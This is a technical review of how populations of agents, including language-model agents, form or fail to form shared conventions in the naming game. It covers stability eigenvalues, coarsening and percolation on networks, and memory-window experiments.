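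Flint and colleagues calculated whether such deviations spread or die out. When deviations are rare, agents with a mismatch in memory almost always meet agents without one, so the equations simplify to a matrix showing how each kind of deviating memory affects the numbers of the others. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the long-run rate at which deviations grow. Deviations die out and consensus is stable if this rate is negative, but they spread and the population moves away from consensus if it is positive. The test has to be done separately for each word.

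A simplified example, which does not come from the study, shows how this works. Suppose agents remember only their latest interaction and always repeat a word after a match. Their policy then consists of two numbers:

- q12 is the chance of saying word 1 after saying 1 and hearing 2.
- q21 is the chance of saying word 1 after saying 2 and hearing 1.

Near consensus on word 1, a stray use of word 2 leaves its speaker with "said 2, heard 1" and its partner with "said 1, heard 2". At their next meetings, they say word 2 with probabilities 1 − q21 and 1 − q12. One stray use therefore leads to 2 − q12 − q21 new ones on average. Stray uses die out if this number is below 1, so consensus on word 1 is stable when

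q12 + q21 > 1

When the population is near consensus on word 2, a stray use of word 1 leaves the same two memories, and agents with those memories say word 1 with probabilities q12 and q21. Consensus on word 2 is therefore stable when q12 + q21 is below 1.

For example, if q12 is 0.7 and q21 is 0.5, each stray use leads on average to 0.8 more near consensus on word 1 and 1.2 more near consensus on word 2. The eigenvalues are −0.2 and 0.2. Under these rules they are always equal and opposite, so the two kinds of consensus can't both be unstable. If agents treat the words alike, q12 + q21 is exactly 1, both eigenvalues are zero, and the population can agree only through chance fluctuations.

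Consensus on word 1 and consensus on word 2 can both be unstable only if agents remember more than one interaction. If they remember only one, an agent that said 1 and heard 2 has the same memory whichever word is close to winning. If they remember two or more, the model can distinguish a memory that is mostly word 1 from one that is mostly word 2, and it might choose the rarer word in both cases.

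This doesn't have to happen often. With a window of five, a mismatch stays in memory for five turns. On each of those turns, the agent that said the stray word has some average chance of repeating it, and so does the agent that heard it. If we ignore agents with more than one mismatch in memory, the average number of further stray uses caused by each one is five times the sum of these two chances. Consensus fails when that number exceeds 1, which happens when the two chances add up to more than about 0.2.

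If a second mismatch in memory makes an agent no more likely to say the stray word, the threshold rises to about 0.26, or 13% for each of the two chances. An agent could therefore say the common word six times out of seven after a single mismatch and still help to undermine consensus.

This resembles what happens when the commitment probability β is below 1/3, since in both cases agents bring back a rival word too often after the population has nearly agreed. It can happen even if agents prefer neither word overall, as long as they are too willing to return to whichever word is rare in their memory.

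### The Llama populations that stay divided

Flint and colleagues give the eigenvalues for all 44 combinations of model and word pair. In 32 of them, consensus on either word is stable, so the word a population settles on depends on where it starts and how its agents respond along the way. These 32 include all the combinations for GPT-4o and Phi-4. In another eight, consensus is stable on one word and unstable on the other, so a large population can settle only on the stable one.

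The table shows an example of each kind, followed by the other four combinations. An eigenvalue of 0 means the published value is zero apart from rounding error.

| Model and words | Eigenvalue, first word | Eigenvalue, second word | Large populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, he/she | −0.830 | −0.574 | reach consensus |
| Llama, American/Mexican | 0.297 | −0.294 | reach consensus |
| Llama, less/more | 0.207 | 0.169 | stay divided |
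| Llama, old/young | 0 | 0.048 | stay divided |
| Llama, husband/wife | 0.092 | 0 | reach consensus |
| Qwen, husband/wife | 0 | −0.041 | reach consensus |

The clearest case is Llama with "less" and "more", the only combination in which both eigenvalues are positive. When the population has almost agreed on "less", the number of agents with "more" in memory grows about 1.5-fold per population round, and when it has almost agreed on "more", the number with "less" in memory grows about 1.4-fold. The population therefore can't settle on either word and stays in active coexistence.

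Llama's other eigenvalues may explain why it is prone to this. For three word pairs, including "American" and "Mexican", they are almost equal and opposite, as they would be for agents that remembered only their latest interaction. That fits Llama's strong tendency to copy its latest partner. An agent that always copied its latest partner would repeat a stray word exactly once and then return to the common one, so on average stray uses would neither spread nor die out. In a model close to this balance, consensus fails if agents are only slightly more likely to bring back rare words.

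"Old" and "young" are harder to explain. Consensus on "young" is unstable, but deviations grow by only about 10% per population round. For "old", the eigenvalue is zero, which physicists call marginal. The test is inconclusive here because the outcome depends on effects it leaves out, such as meetings between two agents that both have a mismatch in memory.

Flint and colleagues attribute the lack of consensus to this combination of an unstable and a marginal state. But Llama has the same combination for "husband" and "wife", and those populations always agree. The eigenvalues alone therefore can't explain why "old" and "young" stay divided.

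Qwen's populations choosing between "husband" and "wife" have a different problem. Consensus on "wife" is stable, and large populations reliably reach it. Consensus on "husband" is marginal, so a small population can drift towards it by chance and then fail to settle there before the simulation ends, after 1,000 population rounds. A small fraction of runs ended this way. (The preprint said that "husband" was unstable and "wife" marginal, but its own table agrees with the later journal version.)

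Small populations still reach consensus on both divided pairs, but the time it takes grows quickly with population size. For "old" and "young", Passaro and colleagues found that 100 agents took an average of 187 population rounds to reach consensus, while 200 agents took 2,160, nearly twelve times as long. For "less" and "more", the same doubling in size increased the time almost 200-fold. Populations of 1,000 agents or more never reached consensus on either pair when agents were matched at random.

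### How well the theory predicts fragmentation

Forecasting division whenever neither word has a negative eigenvalue is correct for 43 of the 44 combinations. The only error is a forecast of division for Llama's "husband" and "wife". Always forecasting consensus is correct for 42, because it misses the two pairs that divided.

Solving the full equations over time does better. According to Flint and colleagues, the equations match the simulations in producing lasting mixtures for the two divided Llama pairs and for no other combination. This agreement is strong evidence that the mean-field approximation works for large populations under random pairing, but weaker evidence about live language models, because the equations and the simulations use the same measured policies.

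The stability test also assumes that an agent with five matches in memory always repeats the successful word. This probably matters in one case from Passaro and colleagues, who started 10,000 Llama agents in full agreement on "short" under random pairing. The population switched to "tall" without any outside push, although the eigenvalue for "short" is −0.071. If Llama sometimes says "tall" even after five matches on "short", new deviations keep appearing. Because the eigenvalue is so close to zero, they die out slowly and can accumulate until the population agrees on "tall" instead.

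Measurement errors matter most for eigenvalues near zero. Flint and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama that stores its parameters with less precision, so the full model's probabilities could differ slightly. This could change the forecast for "old" and "young", but would be less likely to affect "less" and "more". They report that the effects of interaction on preferences, and the growing certainty in larger populations, hold for other payoffs, memory windows and temperatures. They left a systematic study of the divided populations for later.

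*Indirect tipping* provides evidence that the problem isn't limited to one model or pair of words. It tested four models with a memory window of three, having them choose between two names of emotions at a time. For some pairs, including "anticipation" and "trust", consensus on either word was unstable in populations of Llama 3.2, a much smaller model with 3 billion parameters.

The researchers started these populations in agreement on one word, then added agents that always said the other word. Even the smallest group of these agents broke the agreement, but no group, however large, could bring the rest to a stable consensus on its word.

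With a window of three, a stray word has fewer turns to spread. By the same rough calculation as before, the two chances of repeating it must add up to more than about 0.33 for it to spread, so these agents must repeat rare words more readily than agents with a window of five. Llama 3.2 was also the worst of the four models at reading its own history. Asked how often a player had chosen a given word, it answered correctly only 68% of the time. Such mistakes could make it follow the common word less consistently, but the study didn't test this.

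Like the naming game, the theory assumes that agents are paired at random. It predicts fragmentation better because it replaces the game's rule for choosing words with measurements of what each model does. These measured probabilities alone are not enough to predict the outcome when agents have fixed neighbours, since Llama populations can agree on "old" or "young" on some fixed networks.

Measuring the whole policy is practical only for small games. With two words, extending the memory window from five interactions to ten raises the number of possible memories from 1,365 to about 1.4 million. With ten words and a window of five, as in the main experiment of Flint Ashery and colleagues, the number is about ten billion.

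## How agreement spreads on a network: coarsening and percolation

The argument for consensus also assumes that any agent can meet any other, but in most real populations, people and programs deal mainly with a few regular partners. If agents keep the classical rules for adding and deleting words but talk only to fixed neighbours, they still reach consensus eventually, provided that links connect the whole population. However, they reach it by a different process, which can take so long that the population is divided in practice.

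### How neighbours form clusters

The simplest cases are a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, and a square lattice, where each has four. *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games* covers both, along with higher-dimensional lattices.

Neighbours agree quickly because they keep meeting. If 1,024 agents are paired at random, there are 523,776 possible pairs, so two agents who have just met probably won't meet again for a long time. A ring of the same size has only 1,024 pairs, so most neighbours meet several times within a few population rounds. Small clusters form, each a connected group of agents that hold the same single word. Agents hear only their neighbours, so they never collect more than a few words, however large the population.

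Inside a cluster every meeting succeeds and nothing changes. Meetings fail only at the domain walls between clusters, so the success rate can be high while many clusters remain.

### Why domain walls wander

Take a stretch of the ring with users of A on the left and users of B on the right. The wall between them can move only when agents next to it meet:

1. An agent with only A meets its neighbour with only B. The hearer adds the speaker's word and now holds both.
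2. The agent with both words has an A neighbour on one side and a B neighbour on the other. Whichever it meets next, they agree on that neighbour's word three times out of four. Otherwise the neighbour adds the rival word, and the wall becomes one agent wider.
3. If they agree on A, the A cluster has either gained an agent or recovered the one it had nearly lost. The same is true of B.

The rules treat A and B alike, and the wall is equally likely to move left or right, so its path is a random walk. The wall also stays thin. No agent at the wall holds both words about 59% of the time, one does 34% of the time, and several do 7% of the time.

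After T population rounds, the wall's average squared distance from its starting point is 2 × 0.221 × T, according to a calculation that simulations closely matched. The typical distance therefore grows with the square root of time, from about 7 places after 100 population rounds to about 66 after 10,000.

When two walls meet, the cluster between them disappears. The surviving clusters are therefore about as wide as the distance walls have travelled, and their width grows as √(t/N), where t is the number of interactions. We divide by N because each interaction uses one of N links, so a given wall can move only about once every N interactions.

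### From cluster width to time to consensus

The population reaches consensus when one cluster is as wide as the whole network. On a ring, that means √(t/N) = N, so t = N³.

A lattice with d dimensions is only N^(1/d) agents wide. Setting √(t/N) equal to that width gives

t = N^(1 + 2/d)

For a square lattice, where d = 2, this is N². In four dimensions it is N^1.5, the same as the 3/2 law for random pairing, and the formula doesn't apply in higher dimensions.

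On a square lattice, the square-root growth comes instead from the curvature of the walls, which are lines that can bend. An agent at the tip of a bulge has more neighbours in the other cluster than in its own, so it is more likely to end up with the other cluster's word. Bulges therefore flatten and small islands shrink, an effect physicists call surface tension. Tightly curved walls move faster than gently curved ones, so an island twice as wide takes about four times as long to disappear.

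The voter model has no surface tension. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) explains that islands of one opinion in this model develop rougher edges and gradually fall apart, rather than steadily shrinking.

The next table compares the growth laws, without the constants that multiply them.

| Who can meet | Interactions to consensus | Population rounds | Population rounds for N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone (random pairing) | N^1.5 | √N | 32 |
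| Neighbours on a cubic lattice | N^(5/3) | N^(2/3) | 100 |
| Neighbours on a square lattice | N² | N | 1,000 |
| Neighbours on a ring | N³ | N² | 1,000,000 |

The differences between the rows matter more than the constants. As a rough check, the speed of the walls between clusters on the ring implies that once two equal clusters remain among 1,000 agents, one takes over after about 280,000 population rounds on average.

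### Stripes

Agreement on a square lattice takes longer than the formula predicts. The formula implies that the number of population rounds needed grows as the square of the lattice's width. Lipowska and Lipowski (2014), in *Phase transition and fast agreement in Naming Game*, simulated lattices up to 500 agents wide, where earlier simulations had stopped at 100. They found that the number of rounds grows as the width to the power of about 2.61, so doubling the width multiplies the rounds by about six instead of four.

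This happens because two words sometimes form stripes across the lattice. A straight wall has no bulges to flatten, so surface tension doesn't move it. It moves only at random, and more slowly the longer it is. When Lipowska and Lipowski left out the runs in which they detected stripes, the power fell to about 2.2. Their test missed diagonal stripes, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

Stripes do disappear eventually, so this is slow coarsening, but an observer who stopped the run early could easily take them for frozen camps.

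Irregular networks in two dimensions behave similarly. Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2007), in *Naming Games in Two-Dimensional and Small-World-Connected Random Geometric Networks*, modelled sensors scattered at random over an area, each able to reach the others within radio range. A speaker broadcast its word to all its neighbours at once. With up to 5,000 sensors, the width of clusters grew as time to the power of 0.35 to 0.40 instead of 0.5, perhaps because the networks were too small to show the long-run exponent. Increasing the radio range enough to double the number of neighbours cut the time to consensus about sixfold.

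### What shortcuts change

A few long-distance links make consensus much faster. In *Agreement dynamics on small-world networks*, Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues started with a ring on which each agent was linked to several neighbours on either side, and redirected a fraction p of the links to agents chosen at random. The result is called a small-world network because any two agents are only a few steps apart.

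When the fraction p of redirected links is small, the shortcuts are about 1/p places apart, and clusters at first grow as they would on an ordinary ring. After roughly 1/p² population rounds, the clusters are wide enough to contain shortcuts, and the population begins to behave as it would under random pairing. With 1% of links redirected, this takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. The number of interactions needed for consensus then grows with population size N as about N^1.4, instead of N³ as on an ordinary ring.

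The shortcuts slow agreement at first. An agent linked to a distant cluster keeps hearing that cluster's word, so a nearby wall tends to get stuck. But this only delays the walls, and over the whole run more shortcuts mean faster consensus. Ten times as many shortcuts make consensus about 25 times as fast.

*Non equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* reports the same exponent of about 1.4 on networks with links placed at random and on scale-free networks, where a few agents have very many links. The simulations had 1,000 to 50,000 agents. The small difference from 1.5 may be a logarithmic correction that the simulations could not detect.

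Agreement on these networks arrives suddenly rather than through coarsening. Small clusters form early, but their average size stays a tiny share of the population until it jumps to the whole population. Before the jump, many agents hold several words, as they do under random pairing.

Having few neighbours therefore doesn't by itself make consensus slow. An agent with four random neighbours differs from one with four neighbours on a lattice because its neighbours' neighbours are mostly new agents. Consensus takes longer when more of the links form triangles.

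Consensus can be slow even when any two agents are only a few steps apart. This happens on networks shaped like a branching tree and on networks built from nested groups, where each branch or group can settle on its own word before it has heard much from the rest.

### Communities that keep their own words

*Non equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* describes a population of 100 communities. Everyone inside a community could meet, but only single links joined one community to another. Each community soon agreed on its own word, and the number of different words then stayed at 100 for a time that grew with the size of the population.

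A large community that shares one word is unlikely to adopt another from outside. Suppose every member holds only A, and one member picks up B from outside. At its next meeting inside the community, that member drops B three times out of four. Otherwise it passes B on, and two members hold both words. As long as B is rare, the number of members that hold it is three times as likely to fall as to rise at each step, so the chance that it ever reaches ten is about 1 in 30,000. At a wall on a ring, by contrast, the agent with both words has equal support on either side.

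Real friendship networks can be divided enough to keep several words in use for a long time. Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2009), in *The Naming Game in Social Networks*, ran the minimal game on the friendship network of 1,127 American students, who averaged about nine friends each. After 10,000 population rounds, 10% of the 10,000 runs had one word left, 35% had two and 55% had three. Under random pairing, a population of that size would typically agree in about 44 population rounds.

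The researchers also built a small-world network with the same number of agents, average number of links and share of triangles, but no communities, and it reached consensus. The communities therefore explain the delay better than the triangles do.

In the illustrated run, the surviving words followed social divisions. The data covered a high school and a middle school, and late in the run the black and white students in each school formed separate clusters, four in all. The two middle-school clusters merged first, which suggests that friendships there were less segregated.

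The minimal game always reaches consensus on a finite connected network, so such clusters can't coexist "indefinitely", although Lu and colleagues write that they do. The clusters are long-lived, and an observer of a long but finite run can't tell them from frozen ones. A map of the links still shows where clusters are likely to form, but not which word the agents in each will choose.

### Two kinds of percolation

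In percolation, local connections join up until they cross a whole system, like the gaps that let water through ground coffee. In a population of agents, either the links between agents or their agreement can percolate.

Link percolation concerns whether links connect a large share of the agents into a single group. This group is called a giant component if it contains a fixed share of the population, however large the population is. Suppose every pair of agents has the same small chance of being linked. In 1960 Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that a giant component appears once agents average more than one link each, a result that *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) restates. With an average of two links, it contains about 80% of the agents, and with five, over 99%.

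Agents linked by location need more links because they tend to share neighbours. For the scattered sensors, Lu and colleagues give a threshold of about 4.5 links per sensor on average.

A population with many links can still be disconnected if the links are unevenly distributed. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) mapped the trust links among 626 AI agents on a system called the Pilot Protocol. The agents averaged five links each, but the network had 104 separate parts. The largest contained 412 agents, or 66%, and 66 agents had no link to anyone else. If these agents played the naming game along their trust links, the 38 parts with at least two members could each settle on a different word.

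Convention percolation occurs when one cluster of agents using the same word stretches across the whole network. This requires links across the network, but links alone aren't enough. In the population of 100 groups, a path connected any two agents, yet no word spread beyond its own group for a very long time. Convention percolation doesn't guarantee consensus either, because when stripes form, two words each have a cluster that stretches across the lattice.

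### A game that agrees by percolation

Lipowska and Lipowski found a version of the naming game in which convention percolation seems to produce consensus. They made agents with more than one word more likely to be the speaker and left the other rules alone. On a square lattice, the outcome depends on how much more likely:

- If the undecided agents are less than about 28 times as likely to speak, the population reaches consensus by coarsening, and stripes can slow it down.
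- If they are more than about 28 times as likely, some agents always hold several words. Consensus is still possible by chance, but the wait probably grows exponentially with the size of the lattice. This is active coexistence.
- At about 28 times, the population reaches consensus faster than in the ordinary game.

At that point, the number of population rounds grows as L^1.62, where L is the width of the lattice in agents. Since N = L², the number of rounds grows as N^0.81 and the number of interactions as N^1.81. Doubling the width multiplies the number of rounds by about three, compared with six in the ordinary game.

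In snapshots of the lattice, the users of each word are scattered everywhere instead of occupying separate regions. As some words die out, the others seem to become denser, until the users of one word form a connected cluster across the whole lattice. In two dimensions, there is normally room for only one such cluster, which would explain why stripes don't form. The leading word's average cluster also grew as the speaking advantage fell towards 28, as expected near a percolation threshold.

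Lipowska and Lipowski regard this as a partial explanation, because it doesn't account for the value of 1.62. They found no such threshold on a ring, where the population coarsened at every setting they tried.

### Telling a transition from a slow crossover

In a true transition, the behaviour of a very large population changes abruptly when some setting reaches a fixed value, such as 28 in the modified game or a commitment probability of 1/3 under random pairing. Every change is gradual in a finite population, so researchers use finite-size scaling, in which they repeat the measurement at several population sizes and examine how the curves change.

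For two words, let O be the difference between their shares, ignoring which word is ahead. Angle brackets stand for an average over time and over runs. Three quantities are useful to plot against the setting, with one curve for each population size. *Generalized BChS Model with Group Interactions* (2026) gives the formulas for the last two:

- The average lead, ⟨O⟩. At a true transition, its change becomes steeper as N grows.
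- The susceptibility, N(⟨O²⟩ − ⟨O⟩²), which measures how much the lead fluctuates. At a continuous transition its peak rises with N, and the position of the peak settles down.
- The Binder cumulant, 1 − ⟨O⁴⟩/(3⟨O²⟩²). It is 2/3 when the lead is steady, as in consensus, and close to 0 when the population fluctuates around an even split. At a continuous transition, the curves for different sizes cross at nearly the same point.

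*Opinion dynamics on social proximity disordered networks* (2026) describes a true transition. Agents in its model sometimes refuse to conform, and consensus breaks down when they refuse too often. The Binder curves for different population sizes cross at nearly the same level of nonconformity, and the breakdown is sharper in larger populations.

*Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model* (2026) shows the alternative in a model of neighbourhood segregation. Its curves for grids 40, 80 and 160 agents wide never cross, and the apparent threshold keeps moving in the same direction as the grid grows.

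The logarithmic plot used to measure scaling exponents also helps distinguish slow coarsening from active coexistence. Coarsening usually gives a straight line, while active coexistence gives a curve that bends upwards. The test isn't infallible, since Lipowska and Lipowski saw signs of an upward bend in the ordinary game on a cubic lattice, where flat sheets may separate the clusters and last even longer than stripes.

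The sensor networks show a crossover. Lu and colleagues added p long-distance links per sensor, or Np in total for N sensors. When they multiplied each time to consensus by p^1.10 and plotted the result against Np, measurements for different values of N and p fell on a single curve. In population rounds, the time grows as N^1.10 when Np is well below 1, as it does without shortcuts, but only as N^0.31 when Np is well above 1.

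Shortcuts start to speed up consensus when the whole network has roughly one of them, which is a density of about 1/N in a population of N agents. This threshold shrinks towards zero as the population grows, so even very rare shortcuts will speed up consensus if the population is large enough.

### People on a ring

Centola and Baronchelli tested the effect of networks on people in their 2015 experiment. Some participants had four neighbours on a ring, two on each side, some had four neighbours chosen at random, and some could meet anyone. All participants saw the same screens and did not know how many neighbours they had.

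When any two participants could meet, the groups agreed on one name. In groups of 24, every participant was using it after 20 to 22 turns each, or 10 to 11 population rounds. A group of 96 took a similar time to agree, although its members had suggested 120 different names.

In the sparse networks, several names survived. The most popular one had an average share of 30% on the ring and 33% on the random networks, and never more than 45%. On the ring, neighbours sometimes matched in half of their meetings by the fourth turn, but never in more than 75%.

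These results agree with the naming game's account of the early stages, in which repeated meetings produce quick local agreement that then delays wider agreement. The trials were too short to show whether the sparse groups would have stayed divided. Those with 24 people lasted about 25 turns each and those with 48 about 30, which is equivalent to 12 to 15 population rounds. When Centola and Baronchelli simulated the naming game with 48 agents, consensus took about 90 population rounds on a random network and more than 500 on a ring.

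The simulation is a reasonable guide, because 95% of the participants' choices were consistent with the naming game's rules. Replacing the other 5% with random choices did not change the simulated outcome. Most likely, coarsening was slow and the experiment ended long before the groups could have agreed.

### Language models on a lattice

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed language models on a square lattice and compared them with the Ising model of magnets. Each agent's state was "yes" or "no". The program repeatedly picked an agent at random, gave the model the states of that agent's four neighbours and asked which state it would like to have. Agents did not play in pairs, earn points or keep memories, so the set-up is much closer to the Ising model than to the naming game.

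De Nobili fitted the answers with the formula

chance of "yes" = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(h + Jk)))

where k is the number of neighbours in state "yes" minus the number in state "no". J measures the influence of the neighbours, and h measures the model's own preference for "yes".

The preference was much stronger than the neighbours' influence in all three models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was the most responsive to neighbours, with an influence J of about 0.35 and a preference h of about 2.8 at the lowest temperature. At those values, an agent surrounded by four neighbours in state "no" would still choose "yes" about 94% of the time. The populations agreed mainly because every agent had the same preference, so neighbours had few disagreements to resolve.

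This also rules out a true Ising transition, which requires that agents have no preference between the two states. If they have a preference, raising the temperature produces a smooth crossover from agreement to disorder.

The susceptibility did peak, and the peak's height grew as a power of the lattice's width. In the Ising model, the exponent is 1.75. De Nobili measured 1.02 for Llama 3.1, 1.75 for Microsoft's phi4-mini and 2.01 for Mistral with 7 billion parameters. De Nobili treats the phi4-mini match as a coincidence because its agents hardly responded to their neighbours. The lattices were also small, from 10 to 24 agents wide for two of the models and up to 30 for Mistral.

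Mistral's value may come from how De Nobili combined the runs. The program swapped the labels "yes" and "no" in half of them. Near the peak, the lead was almost 100% in one half of the runs and about 50% in the other. Pooling two such groups gives a variance of about 0.06 at any lattice size. Susceptibility is the variance times the number of agents, so this contribution grows as the square of the lattice's width. For a lattice 35 agents wide, it alone would be about 70, close to the reported peak of around 80.

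*Physics of Agents* (2026) also fits a magnet-like model to language-model agents on four different networks and looks for a critical temperature. It varies the temperature of the fitted model, so the peaks it finds describe how that model would behave with more or less randomness. The language models themselves never ran at those settings.

The work closest to percolation in this literature is about beliefs. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how likely a language model is to adopt a claim when a given number of its peers endorse it. The probability rose steeply around a threshold, and claims spread further on networks with many triangles than on random ones. In the naming game, triangles delay consensus. The two results are compatible because triangles help a group reinforce a belief that needs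 several endorsements, but also help neighbouring groups reinforce different words.

No one appears to have measured convention percolation among language-model agents. The 16-agent networks of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert are too small for it, but some of the populations that Passaro and colleagues simulated are much larger and would be suitable. Researchers would need a record of each agent's word and position in the network. They could then find the largest connected group that shares a word and plot its share of the population at several population sizes.

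## How memory preserves rival conventions in small networks

When classical naming-game agents talk only to fixed neighbours, rival words can last a long time, but the boundaries between the groups using them drift until one word remains. Language-model agents also carry a record of past exchanges, and a longer record seems to hold those boundaries in place. The main evidence comes from an experiment by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert that varied both the memory window and the network.

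### Eight networks and three memory windows

The agents in the experiment were instances of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, placed on eight networks that Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had used in a 2012 study of collaborative learning. Every network has 16 agents with three neighbours each, so the networks differ only in who is linked to whom. Agents chose from ten letters and saw their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions, depending on the run. Each run lasted 1,600 interactions, and there were 18 runs for each combination of network and memory length, or 432 in all. In a separate test of 2,000 prompts that showed no past interactions, the model chose all ten letters about equally often, so the agents shared no initial favourite.

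Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call four of the networks decentralised and four centralised. "Centralised" is slightly misleading, because no agent has more links than any other. The centralised networks are more like chains of small, tight groups. Their most distant agents are 6 to 9 steps apart, compared with 3 to 6 in the decentralised networks. On average, 37% to 50% of the pairs among an agent's neighbours are linked, compared with 0% to 25% in the decentralised networks.

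An agent with three neighbours and a window of ten interactions has about three interactions with each neighbour in its history. But the history doesn't identify the neighbours, and the prompt mentions only "another agent". An agent between two groups therefore can't learn to use one letter with one neighbour and a different letter with another.

### What longer memory changed

The table gives the success rate over the last 50 interactions and the settling time (explained below). The third column converts failures into links, assuming each agent sticks to one letter.

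| Networks and memory window | Successful interactions | Links between agents that disagree, out of 24 | Settling time (interactions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised, 2 | 99.6% | 0.1 | 419 |
| Decentralised, 5 | 91.5% | 2.0 | 482 |
| Decentralised, 10 | 85.2% | 3.6 | 615 |
| Centralised, 2 | 94.2% | 1.4 | 926 |
| Centralised, 5 | 90.6% | 2.3 | 284 |
| Centralised, 10 | 89.1% | 2.6 | 190 |

With a window of two, the decentralised networks almost always reached consensus. A divided population has at least one link between agents that disagree, so at least 4% of its interactions should fail. The average failure rate was 0.4%, so at most about one run in ten could have been divided.

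Longer memory lowered the success rate in both groups of networks, and more steeply in the decentralised ones. It also left more conventions in use, measured by the number of different letters still used near the end of each run. That number rose by a similar amount in both groups and was higher in the centralised networks at every memory window. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert describe the number in decentralised networks as close to a single convention, but that can't be true of most runs with a window of ten, since 15% of interactions were still failing.

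With a window of ten, agents in centralised networks matched more often than agents in decentralised ones (89.1% against 85.2%), yet more conventions survived in the centralised networks. These two results can happen together because tight groups that use different letters cause few failures, as in the example of two camps of eight. Across all windows, the type of network had no significant effect on the success rate but a large effect on the number of surviving conventions.

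Earlier studies of cooperation had suggested that a medium-length memory might work best. In this experiment, more memory consistently meant more surviving conventions.

In the classical literature, memory refers to how many words an agent's inventory can hold. Lu and colleagues note that agreement can be slower when agents can hold only a few. A larger inventory does little to preserve rival words, because an agent deletes them all after one success, whereas a longer memory window keeps them in a language model's prompt.

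### Why faster settling means faster fragmentation

Longer memory made decentralised networks settle more slowly and centralised networks much faster. With a memory window of two, the centralised networks took more than twice as long as the decentralised ones (926 interactions against 419). With a window of ten, they took less than a third as long (190 against 615).

A run can settle quickly without reaching agreement, because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare each run with its own final state. They count a run as settled once its number of conventions never again rises more than 0.5 above the average for its last 50 interactions. That final number can be one, two or more.

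Suppose two populations go from ten letters to three in 190 interactions. The first stays at three for the rest of the run, while the second keeps losing letters until it reaches consensus after 900 interactions. By this definition, the first population settled almost five times as fast, although it never had fewer letters than the second.

This is probably what happened in the centralised networks. Their groups kept merging until late in the run with a window of two, but stopped merging early with a window of ten, which left more conventions.

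The other half of the reversal, the slowdown in decentralised networks, has weaker support. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert replaced the tolerance of 0.5 with other values and report that the pattern holds for any tolerance up to 1.5. Their figures support this for the centralised networks. But at a tolerance of 1.5, the decentralised networks took 302, 210 and 314 interactions with windows of 2, 5 and 10. The medium window was fastest, and the shortest and longest differed little.

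### The rule that best fits the agents' choices

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied how the agents were choosing by comparing the agents' decisions with two standard rules from the theory of learning in games.

The first is fictitious play, in which an agent assumes that others will go on choosing as they have in the past and picks its best response. In the version that *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) describes, an agent keeps a separate count for every other agent. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's version pools all the partners in the memory window. If b is the share of remembered interactions in which the partner chose a given letter, the expected payoff from that letter is

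100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50

This is highest for the letter that partners chose most often. The agent's own past choices don't matter.

The second rule is reinforcement learning, in which an agent picks the letter that has earned it the highest average payoff. A letter it hasn't tried within the window gets an average of zero.

In the prompt's sample history, an agent plays M against Y, matches its partner on P, then plays P against J. Under fictitious play, Y, P and J are tied because partners chose each of them once. Under reinforcement learning, P is clearly the best choice, averaging 25 points, and M is the worst at −50.

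Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better than reinforcement learning at every window, measured by the probability each rule gave to the letters they chose. Its advantage was largest with a window of two. One likely reason is that when an agent has just failed with two different letters, reinforcement learning leaves the eight untried letters tied at zero, so its prediction is vague. Fictitious play narrows the choice to the one or two letters that the agent's partners used.

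The rule the model follows may depend on the prompt, which told the model to decide which letter was most likely to succeed next. That is close to an instruction to use fictitious play. Both rules ignore the order of events within the window, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested no rule that gives recent interactions more weight. Llama 3.1 strongly favoured its latest partner's word in the experiments with random pairing. If Gemini does the same to some degree, a window of ten acts like a shorter one.

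Even so, fictitious play helps to explain fragmentation, because it allows rival camps to persist indefinitely, which the naming game rules out. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) points out that a population using this rule can stop changing in any pure Nash equilibrium, a state in which each agent makes a definite choice and none could do better by changing its choice alone. Consensus is one such state, but a split into two camps can be another. An agent with two neighbours in its own camp and one outside earns (100 + 100 − 50)/3 = 50 points per interaction on average. If it switched to the outside letter, it would earn (100 − 50 − 50)/3 = 0, so it has no reason to switch, and neither do its neighbours if they are in the same position.

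Simulations without language models show the same effect. In *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010), where agents always chose the best response to their neighbours, tightly knit communities could keep a convention with a lower payoff than its rival, and the network became polarised.

### How longer memory pins a domain wall

The equilibrium argument doesn't account for memory, and by itself it would predict too much fragmentation. A split into two camps is an equilibrium for any memory window, yet with a window of two the decentralised networks nearly always settled on one convention. Memory matters because an agent sees only a sample of its neighbours' choices, and a short sample can easily mislead it.

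A simple calculation, which is not from the study, shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an agent at a domain wall has two neighbours in its own camp and one outside. The neighbours never change their letters, and each remembered interaction is equally likely to be with any of the three. The agent picks the letter its partners chose most often, or picks at random if there is a tie.

An agent with a window of two remembers the outsider twice with probability 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. It remembers one choice of each letter with probability 4/9, and then picks the outside letter half the time. Its total chance of picking the outside letter is therefore 1/9 + 2/9, or 33%. The same calculation gives 21% for a window of five and 14% for a window of ten.

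With a window of two, the agent picks the outside letter at a rate exactly equal to the share of its neighbours outside the camp. This is the same rate as in the voter model, where an agent copies one partner at random. Longer windows make the agent more likely to follow the local majority. With a window of 50, it would pick the outside letter less than 1% of the time.

In the same position, with the same three unchanging neighbours, an agent following the classical naming game's rules for adding and deleting words would say the outside word about 26% of the time. Memory windows of five and ten therefore hold a wall more firmly than the classical rules do, while a window of two holds it less firmly. The longer windows keep walls in place that would wander in the classical game.

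The calculation ignores how long each lapse lasts. A window of ten changes by only one entry at a time, so an agent that switches to the outside letter tends to keep using it for several turns. This gives its neighbours more time to follow, so the wall can still move, though rarely.

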